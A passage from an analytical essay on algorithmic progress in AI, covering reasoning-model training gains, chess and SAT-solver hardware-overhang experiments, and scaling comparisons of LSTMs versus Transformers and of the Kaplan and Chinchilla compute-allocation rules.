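Scale still matters. Gandhi and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed more of the useful habits than the 3-billion-parameter one, although it still rarely backtracked. DeepSeek's larger models succeeded where its smaller ones failed, but the models also differed in design and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Guo and colleagues themselves credit the large amount of maths and code in the pre-training data, which gave DeepSeek-V3-Base plausible solutions for reinforcement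 learning to select from. A larger model probably learns more from the same reasoning text, and training on more of that text can probably make up for a smaller size.

### Whether the training adds new abilities

Yue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current reinforcement learning methods only select from what a base model can already do. If so, the base model's occasional successes limit what the training can achieve. They found that the base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used, and that the range of problems a model could solve often shrank during training. Six popular algorithms gave similar results. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, could add new patterns of reasoning.

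This is compatible with large gains in ordinary use. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If training raises the 5% to 80%, the model becomes far more useful even though it could already solve the problem, because a user can usually get a right answer by asking once, without having to pick it out from many attempts.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the limit, arguing that training on a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond what its base model can do. The formula for mixed groups makes this plausible, because success on easier problems could raise p on harder ones until they produce useful groups. The disagreement matters more for how far the method can go than for when o1 appeared.

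### The size of the jump

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimate the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training by calculating how many times as much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1's score on a test. They base the calculation on a curve relating the pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their scores on that test, and they assume that o1 was trained from GPT-4o.

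On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, the gain was a factor of about 9. Across several tests and pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude models, it ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Comparisons of the Claude models suggest that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally, or a factor of roughly three each. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts, but longer thinking made the later Claude model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens per answer.

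A tenfold gain equals about 1.6 years of growth in training compute at 4.1-fold a year. It would look like a sudden jump to anyone following test scores, but ordinary scaling might have produced a similar score by 2026. This assumes there would be enough text for the larger pre-training runs, which Epoch AI doubts for very large gains.

The estimate is rough because nobody outside the companies knows for certain which base models they used, and because the fitted curve ignores improvements in pre-training. The gain varied by task. About a tenth of the tests in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement, and OpenAI reportedly found little benefit for personal writing. We also can't tell from an estimate at one scale whether reasoning training helps larger base models more, as a scale-dependent method would.

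### Whether it could have worked in 2022 or 2023

The reinforcement learning itself would have been affordable two years earlier. If price-performance improved by 49% a year, R1-Zero's run would have cost about $450,000 then. OpenAI or Google could have afforded even ten times that amount, to allow for experiments.

The need for a good enough base model is a more serious obstacle, and the answer differs between the two years. GPT-4, which OpenAI had in 2022 and released in March 2023, was presumably good enough to solve many school-level maths problems some of the time. In 2022, most researchers outside the largest companies had only much weaker models, which could handle only a few thousand tokens at once, much less than R1 uses on a typical contest problem. We would expect STaR and similar methods to plateau with such models, as they did, but flaws in the early methods could also have caused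 the plateau.

Epoch AI gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model, which took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020. A company could have used that much compute five years earlier, but it couldn't have trained the same model, because much of the progress since then probably came from better training data, some of it written by larger models.

A reasonable guess is that OpenAI could have had a modest reasoning model in 2023, about a year before o1. For groups that depended on published base models, the method became feasible only in 2024, and several used it within months. The lag was therefore probably much shorter than the seven years for AlexNet, and OpenAI may have shortened it further by getting the method to work long before the public saw it. The most direct check would be to run R1-Zero's training on a base model from 2022, with the longer answers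 and larger number of steps that STaR lacked.

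## Experiments that run later methods on earlier hardware

Running a much later program on older hardware shows whether that hardware was already good enough to reach a milestone. The experimenter tests the program on hardware from past years and looks for the earliest year in which it would have reached the milestone. If that year is well before the milestone was actually reached, there was a hardware overhang. Running the old program on new hardware shows how far faster machines alone would have taken the old method.

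Chess suits these tests well because many old programs still run and their ratings go back to the 1980s.

### Stockfish on the computers of the 1990s

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, had 30 processors and 480 chips made for chess. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, asked how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software. He used Stockfish 8, a program from 2016 that searches without a neural network. It reached Kasparov's level, about 2,850 Elo, on a 100 MHz 486 processor from 1994.

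Hippke repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021):

1. A rating list gave Stockfish 8 a rating of 3,302 on a 2.4 GHz Athlon processor with 15 minutes for 40 moves. That is 22.5 seconds a move, or about 17.5 million positions.
2. A modern four-core computer searches that many positions in about 2.24 seconds, so 90 seconds for 40 moves reproduced the same strength.
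3. He matched this version against a copy with half the time and calculated the rating difference from the results.
4. He kept halving the time, 12 times in all.

| Positions searched per move (thousands) | Elo | Loss from halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476 | 3,302 | – |
| 8,738 | 3,288 | 14 |
| 4,369 | 3,268 | 20 |
| 2,185 | 3,240 | 28 |
| 1,092 | 3,205 | 35 |
| 546 | 3,097 | 108 |
| 273 | 3,030 | 67 |
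| 137 | 2,977 | 53 |
| 68 | 2,802 | 175 |
| 34 | 2,716 | 86 |
| 17 | 2,439 | 277 |
| 9 | 2,238 | 201 |
| 4 | 1,903 | 335 |

The total loss was 272 points over the first six halvings and 1,127 over the last six. The losses don't change smoothly from one halving to the next, even though Hippke raised the number of games to 1,000 in the second half of the experiment.

To match these speeds to years, he looked up how fast Stockfish 8 runs on processors that cost less than $1,000 when new. A 386 from 1989 searches about 1,000 positions a second, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 about 6,200, and a 500 MHz Pentium III from 1999 about 127,000. He concluded that a home computer from 1997 could have played at Kasparov's level running Stockfish 8, whereas home computers running the chess programs of their own time didn't reach that level until about 2006. He estimated the overhang at no more than about ten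 years.

The 1997 date looks too late based on Hippke's figures. At 22.5 seconds a move, the 1995 Pentium searches about 140,000 positions, which corresponds to about 2,977 Elo in the table, more than 100 points above Kasparov. But Hippke warns that his speeds for years before 2000 could be wrong by a factor of a few. A range of 1994 to 1997 seems fair, which makes the overhang 9 to 12 years.

The date for contemporary programs is firmer. AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of AI progress, also gives 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2,902 and Kasparov 2,851. This estimate isn't independent of Hippke's, since both use the same Swedish rating list. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found one notable jump in that list, equal to four years of ordinary progress, but it came in 2008, two years after that date.

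Deep Blue won in 1997, so better software on a home computer would have brought the milestone forward by at most about three years. IBM's money made up for Deep Blue's weaker software. A team with Stockfish and IBM's budget could presumably have won even earlier, but Hippke didn't test large parallel machines.

### Memory and tuning

Hippke gave the slowed-down program as much memory as the fast one, which may have overstated its strength on old hardware. He later reported that memory size changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points, so the effect is probably small for mid-1990s machines, though it could be larger for the 386.

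Other errors make the overhang look too small. Stockfish 8 needed recompiling to run on old processors, and Hippke guessed that properly adapting the code to them might make it a few times faster. He also found that games between versions of the same program exaggerate rating differences. The ratings at the bottom of the table come from a chain of such games, so they may understate how well Stockfish plays on slow machines.

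The size of the overhang depends on the method too. Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium. Its larger networks might not fit on such a machine. The overhang also shrinks on the slowest machines, where even Stockfish can't search enough positions to play well.

### An old program on new hardware

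In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano called for tests of old and new chess engines on both old and new hardware, and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing set. He wanted to separate software improvements that help on any machine from those that only adapt the software to faster machines. A new engine's advantage over an old one reflects both kinds of improvement on new hardware, but only the first kind on old hardware.

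Hippke tried the second test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). He ran Rebel 6, from a series of programs that had been among the strongest of the 1980s and 1990s, against a current Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. Faster hardware couldn't close the gap, but we can't tell how wide the gap is because Rebel never scored.

Hippke then compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one, but the speed of a good home processor rose only eightfold over those eight years. Giving the older version eight times the compute raised its rating by 189 points, which is 50% of the gap between the versions in an independent rating list and 30% of the larger gap that Stockfish's developers measured. Hippke therefore credited hardware with 30% to 50% of the progress and software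 with the rest. He tested only games of 30 seconds or less, and the 2021 version used a trained neural network to judge positions.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes a larger share of progress to hardware, crediting computing power with 49% to 94% of the improvement in five fields, including chess and Go. The two results may not conflict, because hardware's share depends on the period and the level of play. Doubling the compute gains a chess program hundreds of rating points at low speeds, but only about 14 at high speeds. Hardware therefore looks decisive at first, but most later progress has to come from software.

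A commenter on Christiano's post doubted that chess was a good guide to AI in general. Chess programs improved through a long series of small, specialised tricks, and people chose chess for these tests partly because its progress was steady. A field with a single large breakthrough might have a much longer overhang, or none.

### Logic problems on a 1999 computer

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, used a real computer from 1999, a Pentium III, whereas Hippke only simulated slow computers. They tested SAT solvers, programs that take a logical formula and look for a way to make it true. They ran three old solvers, from 1996 to 2003, and three new ones, from 2016 to 2019, on both the Pentium III and a computer from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number of problems that each group solved.

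| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better overall than old solvers on the new one. However, the best old solver on the new computer solved 93 problems, more than the weakest new solver did on the old computer.

Better software alone added 41 problems and better hardware alone added 27, but together they added 138, about twice the sum. Much of the new solvers' advantage appeared only on the new computer. We would expect this if developers write software for the computers they have. However, the number of problems solved isn't an even scale of difficulty, and Fichte and colleagues left out very large recent problems because the old computer couldn't handle them.

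### AlexNet's accuracy with less compute

For neural networks, researchers can count the operations a newer design needs and calculate how long an older machine would take to run them. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained a series of image-recognition networks and measured how much compute each needed to match their version of AlexNet. By 2019, the most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had halved every 16 months, while hardware improving at the rate of Moore's law would have become about 11 times more efficient over the same seven years.

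Most of the saving came from needing fewer passes through the training images. EfficientNet-b0 needed 4 passes, compared with 90 for AlexNet, and half as much arithmetic per image. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed more than twice as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet, but so few passes that it used 4.3 times less compute overall.

If the price of computing falls tenfold every four years, a 44-fold saving makes training feasible 6.6 years earlier. This moves the central estimate for AlexNet from about 2005 to 1998. With the same saving, Bunyip, a cluster built in 2000, would have needed 18 hours instead of 33 days if it ran at its usual speed. In practice it would have been slower, partly because a newer network may not use old chips efficiently. ImageNet also didn't exist yet.

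The factor of 44 depends on several choices. AlexNet got within half a point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping it there would have reduced the factor to 30. Hernandez and Brown also changed the schedule that controls how fast the newer networks learn, which often raised the networks' measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. According to *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a LessWrong post about the study *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, the estimated pace of progress can vary about tenfold with the target accuracy. But Hernandez and Brown found nearly the same pace when they used ResNet-50's higher accuracy as the target, with the compute required halving every 17 months.

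Gains were faster on other tasks. In 2017, the Transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. But these comparisons all start from a system that could already do the task, so they leave out how much compute AlexNet itself saved over earlier methods. Hernandez and Brown think that may have been the larger gain. They didn't try to measure it, because scaling up the older methods until they matched AlexNet would be hard to do or even to estimate.

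### A language model on ENIAC

The savings in these experiments range from tens of times to perhaps a thousandfold. Training a current language model in the 1940s would have required a far larger saving. MIT FutureTech estimates that a training run on ENIAC would have cost $9 billion trillion, assuming that the machine did 500 operations a second at full capacity for nine years. One ENIAC would have completed about 1.4×10^11 operations in that time, so a run of 10^26 operations would have needed 700 trillion ENIACs for nine years. With a method a billion times more efficient, the run would have cost $9 trillion.

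By 2012, computing had become cheap enough for better methods to matter. The same run would have cost $12 billion on Titan, and a 44-fold saving would have cut that to about $270 million. These figures assume a method broadly like today's, so they don't rule out a very different and much cheaper one. But they show that nobody could have trained such a model in 1946 with today's methods, even with all the later improvements.

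### Running a method and discovering it

Running Stockfish 8 on a 1995 processor tests a program that has already been developed. In the comments on *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a LessWrong commenter argued that such "time-travel comparisons" are useful for forecasting but "are not causal models of research". Better algorithms come from many experiments, most of which fail, so the compute used in one successful run is only a lower bound on the compute used to find the method. The commenter added that early versions of some modern network designs existed by 1989, but nobody could use them or show that they were good ideas until more compute was available. The writer Gwern took a similar view in a 2024 interview, describing progress in deep learning as the product of compute, data and trial and error.

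Stockfish's development fits this objection, because mid-1990s computers could run Stockfish 8 but may not have provided enough compute to develop it. According to Hippke, its developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games, often with 30 seconds a side. A thousand such games take about 17 hours on a modern four-core computer. On the 1995 Pentium, the same games at the same depth of search would take 2.4 years. Developers in 1995 could have played shallower games or shared the work among many machines, but they still could not have tested nearly as many ideas.

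EfficientNet has the same problem. Its design came from an automated search through many possible networks, but the 44-fold figure counts only the final training run. The compute saving would be smaller for anyone who had to run the search first.

Another commenter replied that researchers mostly find better algorithms in many small runs and know roughly how a large run will turn out before they start it. A similar dispute followed *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, which claimed that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A critic answered that the three largest had all begun at tiny scale, but conceded that today's versions probably owe something to larger experiments.

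If the critic is right, researchers didn't need the largest machines of their day to find new methods. But they may still have needed more compute than was available decades earlier, because a small experiment today may use more than a whole laboratory had in 1995. The chess tests show that the wait until 2006 wasn't because home computers were too slow to play at Kasparov's level. They don't show whether developers lacked the compute to find better programs or hadn't thought of them.

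Hernandez and Brown describe an experiment that would come closer to testing how compute affects discovery. Physicists and mathematicians who knew nothing of modern machine learning would work on its problems without access to modern results. Giving some of them only the compute of an earlier decade would show how much having less compute slowed them down. Hernandez and Brown didn't attempt anything like it because it would be very expensive.

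## Controlled scaling experiments: which methods pay off only at large compute

Running a newer method on an old computer shows how much compute it saves at one level of performance, but not whether the saving would be the same with a thousand times more compute. To find that out, researchers have to train both the old and new methods at several sizes and compare how fast each improves as size increases. They have done this most thoroughly for language models, where one well-known estimate of algorithmic progress is far larger than the known improvements seem to explain.

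### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Each had a published or newly measured score on one of three standard text collections, based on how much probability the model gave to the words that came next. They fitted a scaling law with the added assumption that better methods make every parameter and word of training text more useful by a fixed percentage each year. On this assumption, the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

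A little over 14 such halvings between 2014 and 2023 make a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation because they did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, and they attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in scores to scaling.

Methods and compute improved together, so their effects are hard to separate in the historical record. Ho and colleagues also tried versions of their model in which the exponents of the scaling law changed, and these fitted the data almost as well. The record is therefore consistent with either a steady flow of new methods that help at any scale or a few methods that became more valuable as compute grew. A group with a fixed budget would have got most of the 22,000-fold gain in the first case, but very little of it in the second.

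Writing for Epoch AI in 2026, Anson Ho accepted the further criticism that the estimate assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. According to the researcher Parker Whitfill, correcting for this could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower.

### Removing parts from a small Transformer

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold figure from experiments. They took a modern 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, replaced one part at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same error.

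| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (the rule for what each unit passes on) | 1.17 |
| Rotary position encoding (a way to represent the order of the words) | 1.44 |
| Normalising the numbers before each layer's main calculation instead of after | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Different schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

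The combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains. When four parts were tested separately, their gains multiplied to a factor of 3.55, but reverting all four at once reduced the gain by a factor of only 1.33. From an LSTM (the main design before the Transformer) to a modern Transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old part works worse in a modern network than it did among the parts it was designed for, so testing parts one by one exaggerates the value of each.

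Some improvements are hard to test in such small networks, so the estimates for them come from other studies. These are a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts networks (which use only some of their parameters for each token), up to 3 for better datasets, and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Combined with the improvements that were tested, they come to a factor of about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

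### LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, and can do this for every token in a passage at once.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, all on the same web text with 40 tokens per parameter. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design. Besides the modern Transformer, they trained a "retro" one with four parts reverted to something close to their 2017 versions. They then fitted a scaling law to the best results at 10^16 FLOP and above, using the same error floor of 1.9 for every design.

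The table gives the fitted laws and the errors they imply. The last column extends the lines far beyond the experiments.

| Design | Error above the floor | At 10^16 FLOP | At 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7·C^(−0.067) | 3.36 | 1.33 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9·C^(−0.089) | 2.82 | 0.83 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2·C^(−0.093) | 2.80 | 0.78 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reduce its error to 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reduce it to 2.5. Extending the lines to the compute of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77 times. The lines for the two Transformers have almost the same slope, as do those for Transformers trained with AdamW and with plain gradient descent. Of the changes tested in this way, only the switch from LSTMs to Transformers clearly became more valuable with scale.

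However, both the modern Transformer and the retro version already outperformed the LSTM at 10^16 FLOP, about a fiftieth of what AlexNet used in 2012. At AlexNet's estimated price per operation, a run of that size would have cost about 20 cents in hardware time. By the crossing-curves formula, the lines for the LSTM and the modern Transformer meet at around 10^13 FLOP, but this is so far below the fitted range that the exact figure means little. The Transformer gains more from compute than the LSTM does, as the necessity claim predicts, but contrary to that claim, it also performs better at small scale.

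This conclusion calls for caution, because even the retro Transformer had a modern optimiser, a tuned learning rate and plenty of web text. Ho and colleagues also cite work, including a study of speech, in which LSTMs and convolutional networks were more efficient than Transformers at small scale. The scale at which Transformers become more efficient probably depends on the task and on the length of the passages.

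Counting operations also leaves out one of the Transformer's main advantages. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that an LSTM needs as many sequential steps as there are tokens, while a Transformer needs a fixed number. The Transformer can therefore keep a GPU much busier, though comparing every token with every other takes a lot of compute in long passages. How well the hardware suited the Transformer may have mattered as much as the amount of compute, as Hooker argued about neural networks in general.

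### Dividing compute between parameters and data

The other scale-dependent change is a rule for dividing training compute between model size and the amount of training text. A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to add parameters. Under their rule, a tenfold increase in compute should go toward a model 5.4 times larger, trained on 1.9 times more text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each for the same increase, and trained a model called Chinchilla this way.

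Later studies traced the Kaplan error to several causes. The models were small, the parameter count left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, and every run used the same warm-up period, during which the learning rate rises to its full value.

To estimate the cost of the error, Gundlach and colleagues assume that Hoffmann's formula is correct:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

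where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They calculate the error of a model that follows Kaplan's rule, then work out how little compute would have reached the same error with the best division. Their formula gives the following gains.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6 |
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
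| 10^24 | 18 |

Around 10^19 FLOP, the two rules recommend nearly the same model, so the gain disappears. Above that, Kaplan's rule produces models too large for their training text, and the waste grows with compute. The high estimates of the gain are uncertain, and Ho and colleagues calculated only a two- to fourfold gain for the largest models of early 2024.

This comes closer than the Transformer to a method that pays off only at large compute. Anyone who compared the rules at 10^19 FLOP would have seen no reason to switch. But more compute probably did more to make the mistake expensive than to make the correct rule possible to find, because the causes identified later were mostly measurement errors that careful small experiments could have exposed. The correction came two years after the mistake. For many models of that period, nobody outside the company knows which rule the developers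 followed, so the actual gain is unclear.

### Adding up the gains to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues combine these results at 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for the training compute of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule | 352 |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Changes with the same gain at every scale | 2.6 |
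| Total | about 3,360 |

The gains multiply, so it makes sense to compare their logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total logarithmic gain, and the switch to Transformers alone accounts for 72%. The remaining factor of 2.6 is mostly the estimate for mixture-of-experts networks, which came from other studies.

At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, all the algorithmic changes up to 2023 together give only about a 20-fold gain. Moore's law would have improved hardware about 32-fold in ten years, so for someone who trained only small language models, chips improved faster than algorithms.

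The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's, and it depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest LSTM run took about 10^17 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter and token, and the fitted lines extend five orders of magnitude beyond that. Even the 29-fold gain seems to go slightly beyond the measurements, because the LSTM reaches that error on its fitted line only at about 8×10^17 FLOP.

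A small error in a slope becomes a large one when the line is extended this far. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by raising and lowering the difference between the two exponents by 25%. When they held the measured error at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without holding that error fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, though some of those lines no longer match the experiments. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so where the gains came from is more certain than the figure of 3,360.

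This test assumes that the lines stay straight beyond the small runs. Epoch AI raised the same objection to an earlier version of the work, noting that the degree of scale dependence might change with scale. The close fit to the small runs doesn't rule this out. Larger LSTM runs could test it, and even a few at 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP would cover about half the range of the extrapolation.

The historical data also suggest a smaller gain from the Transformer. Ho and colleagues estimate a 7.2-fold gain (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7), about a tenth of the 77-fold gain reported in *On the Origin*. *On the Origin* compares its figure with a 60-fold gain that it credits to Ho and colleagues, but the closest figure in their paper is the 61-fold saving in translation that Hernandez and Brown had measured.

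Part of the difference arises because Ho's model assumes that the Transformer lowers the error by the same percentage at every scale, so it can't detect a difference in slope. Researchers had also spent years tuning LSTMs for the text collections in Ho's data, which may matter because the LSTMs in the experiments had no such history.

### How the reference method changes the rate

Scale dependence also makes it hard to say how fast algorithms are improving, because the measured gain can grow without any new invention. Suppose a company trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and increases only the compute, by a factor of 4.1 a year. The model's gain over an LSTM given the same compute rises by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, which is an equally correct comparison, the gain stays at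 2 and its growth rate is zero.

Forecasters often add a rate of algorithmic progress to a rate of compute growth. A rate of algorithmic progress measured against an old method while compute was rising partly reflects that rise. If compute growth slowed, measured algorithmic progress would slow too, and the forecast would be too high. Gundlach and colleagues estimate progress relative to an LSTM at about 2.1-fold a year at the compute levels of notable models, compared with 2.8-fold in Ho's estimate.

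If *On the Origin* is right, most of the efficiency gain after 2017 came from one breakthrough, a new design whose value kept growing as companies trained larger models. Because the efficiency curve is smooth, that gain can look like a long series of small discoveries.

### Other methods at two small sizes

Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, use the terms compute-independent and compute-dependent for much the same distinction between constant and scale-dependent gains. They tested five methods in small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. (Henry Josephson, who worked on the study, gives the size of the test model as 165 million in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.)

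Layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention were expected to be compute-independent. FlashAttention reorganises the Transformer's comparisons between tokens so that the GPU moves less data. The other two methods, multi-query attention and sparse attention, were expected to be compute-dependent. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing some of the numbers used in those comparisons, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones.

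| Method | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The study's main result is a 3.5-fold gain from the three compute-independent methods. This agrees with the modest gains that Gundlach and colleagues found in small models, but it falls by half when the model roughly doubles in size. By the study's definition, a compute-independent method should help about equally at both sizes, so these methods seem to matter less as models grow. The 3.5-fold gain comes almost entirely from two of them. The third, FlashAttention, cut one training run from 484 minutes to 320 but hardly changed the number of operations.

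The FlashAttention result also gives a rough idea of the noise. FlashAttention changes how the GPU carries out the calculation but not the method itself, so its true gain in operations should be 1. The measured gain was 1.06, which suggests that differences of several per cent mean little.

A more serious problem is that the gains reported for the compute-dependent methods are inconsistent with their final errors. In the larger model, both methods ended with a lower error than the unmodified network, 3.535 for multi-query attention and 3.418 for sparse attention against 3.542. Both must therefore have reached the unmodified network's final error by the end of the run, so their gains should be at least 1, but Sanderson and colleagues report gains below 1. The improvement from the smaller model to the larger one may be real, but its size can't be determined from these numbers. The runs also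 stopped after 50,000 steps, while fully training the full-size model takes about 600,000.

Above all, the experiments didn't include the methods that matter most to the argument. Sanderson and colleagues credit the Transformer with a 20- to 50-fold gain and mixture-of-experts networks with a 7- to 11-fold gain, but both estimates come from other groups' published results. Multi-query attention is useful mainly for running a finished model, where it made one part of a translation system 12 times faster, so its effect on training is a poor test of whether it depends on scale. Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the total gain, but he relies on the published comparisons, and nearly all the methods he  counts as compute-dependent are the Transformer and its derivatives.

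Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up AI research, thinks small experiments are enough to find better methods. He points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer groups can now afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of advanced chips. On either view, a group could recognise a method that depends on scale with far less compute than the largest runs use, but the tests at two small sizes don't show how much compute is needed.

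### LSTM tuning and training data

The slope of the LSTM line is the weakest measurement in *On the Origin*, because researchers know much less about how to scale LSTMs than Transformers. Results can depend heavily on tuning. For example, removing dropout, which was part of the standard LSTM recipe, lowered a small LSTM's total error from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues made that change and also checked that networks with two LSTM layers did worse than those with one. But they found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and they concede that a thorough search of settings at every size might improve the slope.

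The LSTM's training also passed errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformer worked with passages of 128. This may have held the LSTM back. But 128 tokens is very short, and Ho and colleagues note that Transformers may gain more from passages of over 1,000 tokens. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

The experiments did not include later redesigns of the LSTM, such as xLSTM, which was right for a historical comparison because they didn't exist in 2017. But if a redesigned LSTM scales as well as a Transformer, the steeper slope isn't unique to the Transformer, and another line of research might have achieved it.

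Both designs trained on the same text, so differences in data can't explain the difference in slope. Better data could explain part of the missing 6.5-fold gain, because Ho's method counts it as algorithmic progress and the reconstruction leaves it out. One dataset from 2024 reportedly cut the compute needed by a factor of ten, though most older web collections differ by no more than a factor of three. Better data may also change the slope. Epoch AI considers data the more likely explanation for recent progress, since models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

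### Methods developed for growing compute

Even if the slopes are right, they don't show why the successful methods depend on scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that algorithmic progress has favoured large models, and go so far as to call the evidence conclusive, which seems too strong for an extrapolation of this length. Economists usually calculate an AI system's capability as A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. As an extreme alternative, Cunningham and colleagues consider

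capability = min(A, T) × T,

in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them.

Suppose A is 100 and T is 10. Capability is then 10 × 10 = 100, and raising A to 1,000 changes nothing. Raising T to 100 instead gives 100 × 100 = 10,000, a hundredfold gain from ten times the compute. Raising T again to 1,000 increases capability only tenfold, to 100,000, because the algorithms have become the limit. In this model, compute seems to produce a breakthrough whenever a suitable algorithm already exists.

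But we rarely see known algorithms that lack only the compute to run them. Cunningham and colleagues ask why researchers don't already have such designs for far more capable systems. They answer that researchers have no incentive to look for these designs while compute is scarce, and couldn't check whether they worked. When researchers expect compute budgets to grow, they look for methods that will use the larger budgets well. The methods they found may depend on scale because compute was growing. If it had stayed the same, they might have found better methods for small models instead.

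This possibility weakens the case for necessity, because strong small-scale methods may be lacking only because researchers chose to look elsewhere. It could also explain short lags, since researchers preparing for the next generation of hardware will tend to have a suitable method soon after it arrives. The Transformer fits this explanation of short lags reasonably well, because it suited GPUs and companies scaled it up quickly. But it also beat LSTMs in models small enough to train on a desktop computer, so it fits less well with the idea that researchers neglected small-scale methods.

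Scaling experiments can't show which of these explanations is right, because they compare only methods that researchers have developed. The nearest thing to a control group is academic laboratories, which, according to Cunningham and colleagues, already work on small training runs to some extent. But these laboratories can adopt whatever the large companies publish, so they aren't a clean control.

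## Counts across many advances: compute used, datasets and delays

The case histories and experiments each cover only a few methods. Counting the compute behind many innovations gives a better idea of how much researchers usually need to find one. Barnett did this for the 36 pre-training innovations mentioned earlier, which were used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the estimated compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it.

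Nine of the 36 advances needed almost no compute. Most of these nine are ways to spread a calculation over many chips without changing the result mathematically, so nobody has to train a whole model to check them. Some of the nine still needed a lot of hardware. Researchers tested one on a cluster about as fast as 480 Nvidia H100 chips.

The compute used for the other 27 grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38.

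| Year of innovation | Number that needed training runs | Under 2×10^21 FLOP | Over 6×10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2021 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| 2022–2023 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
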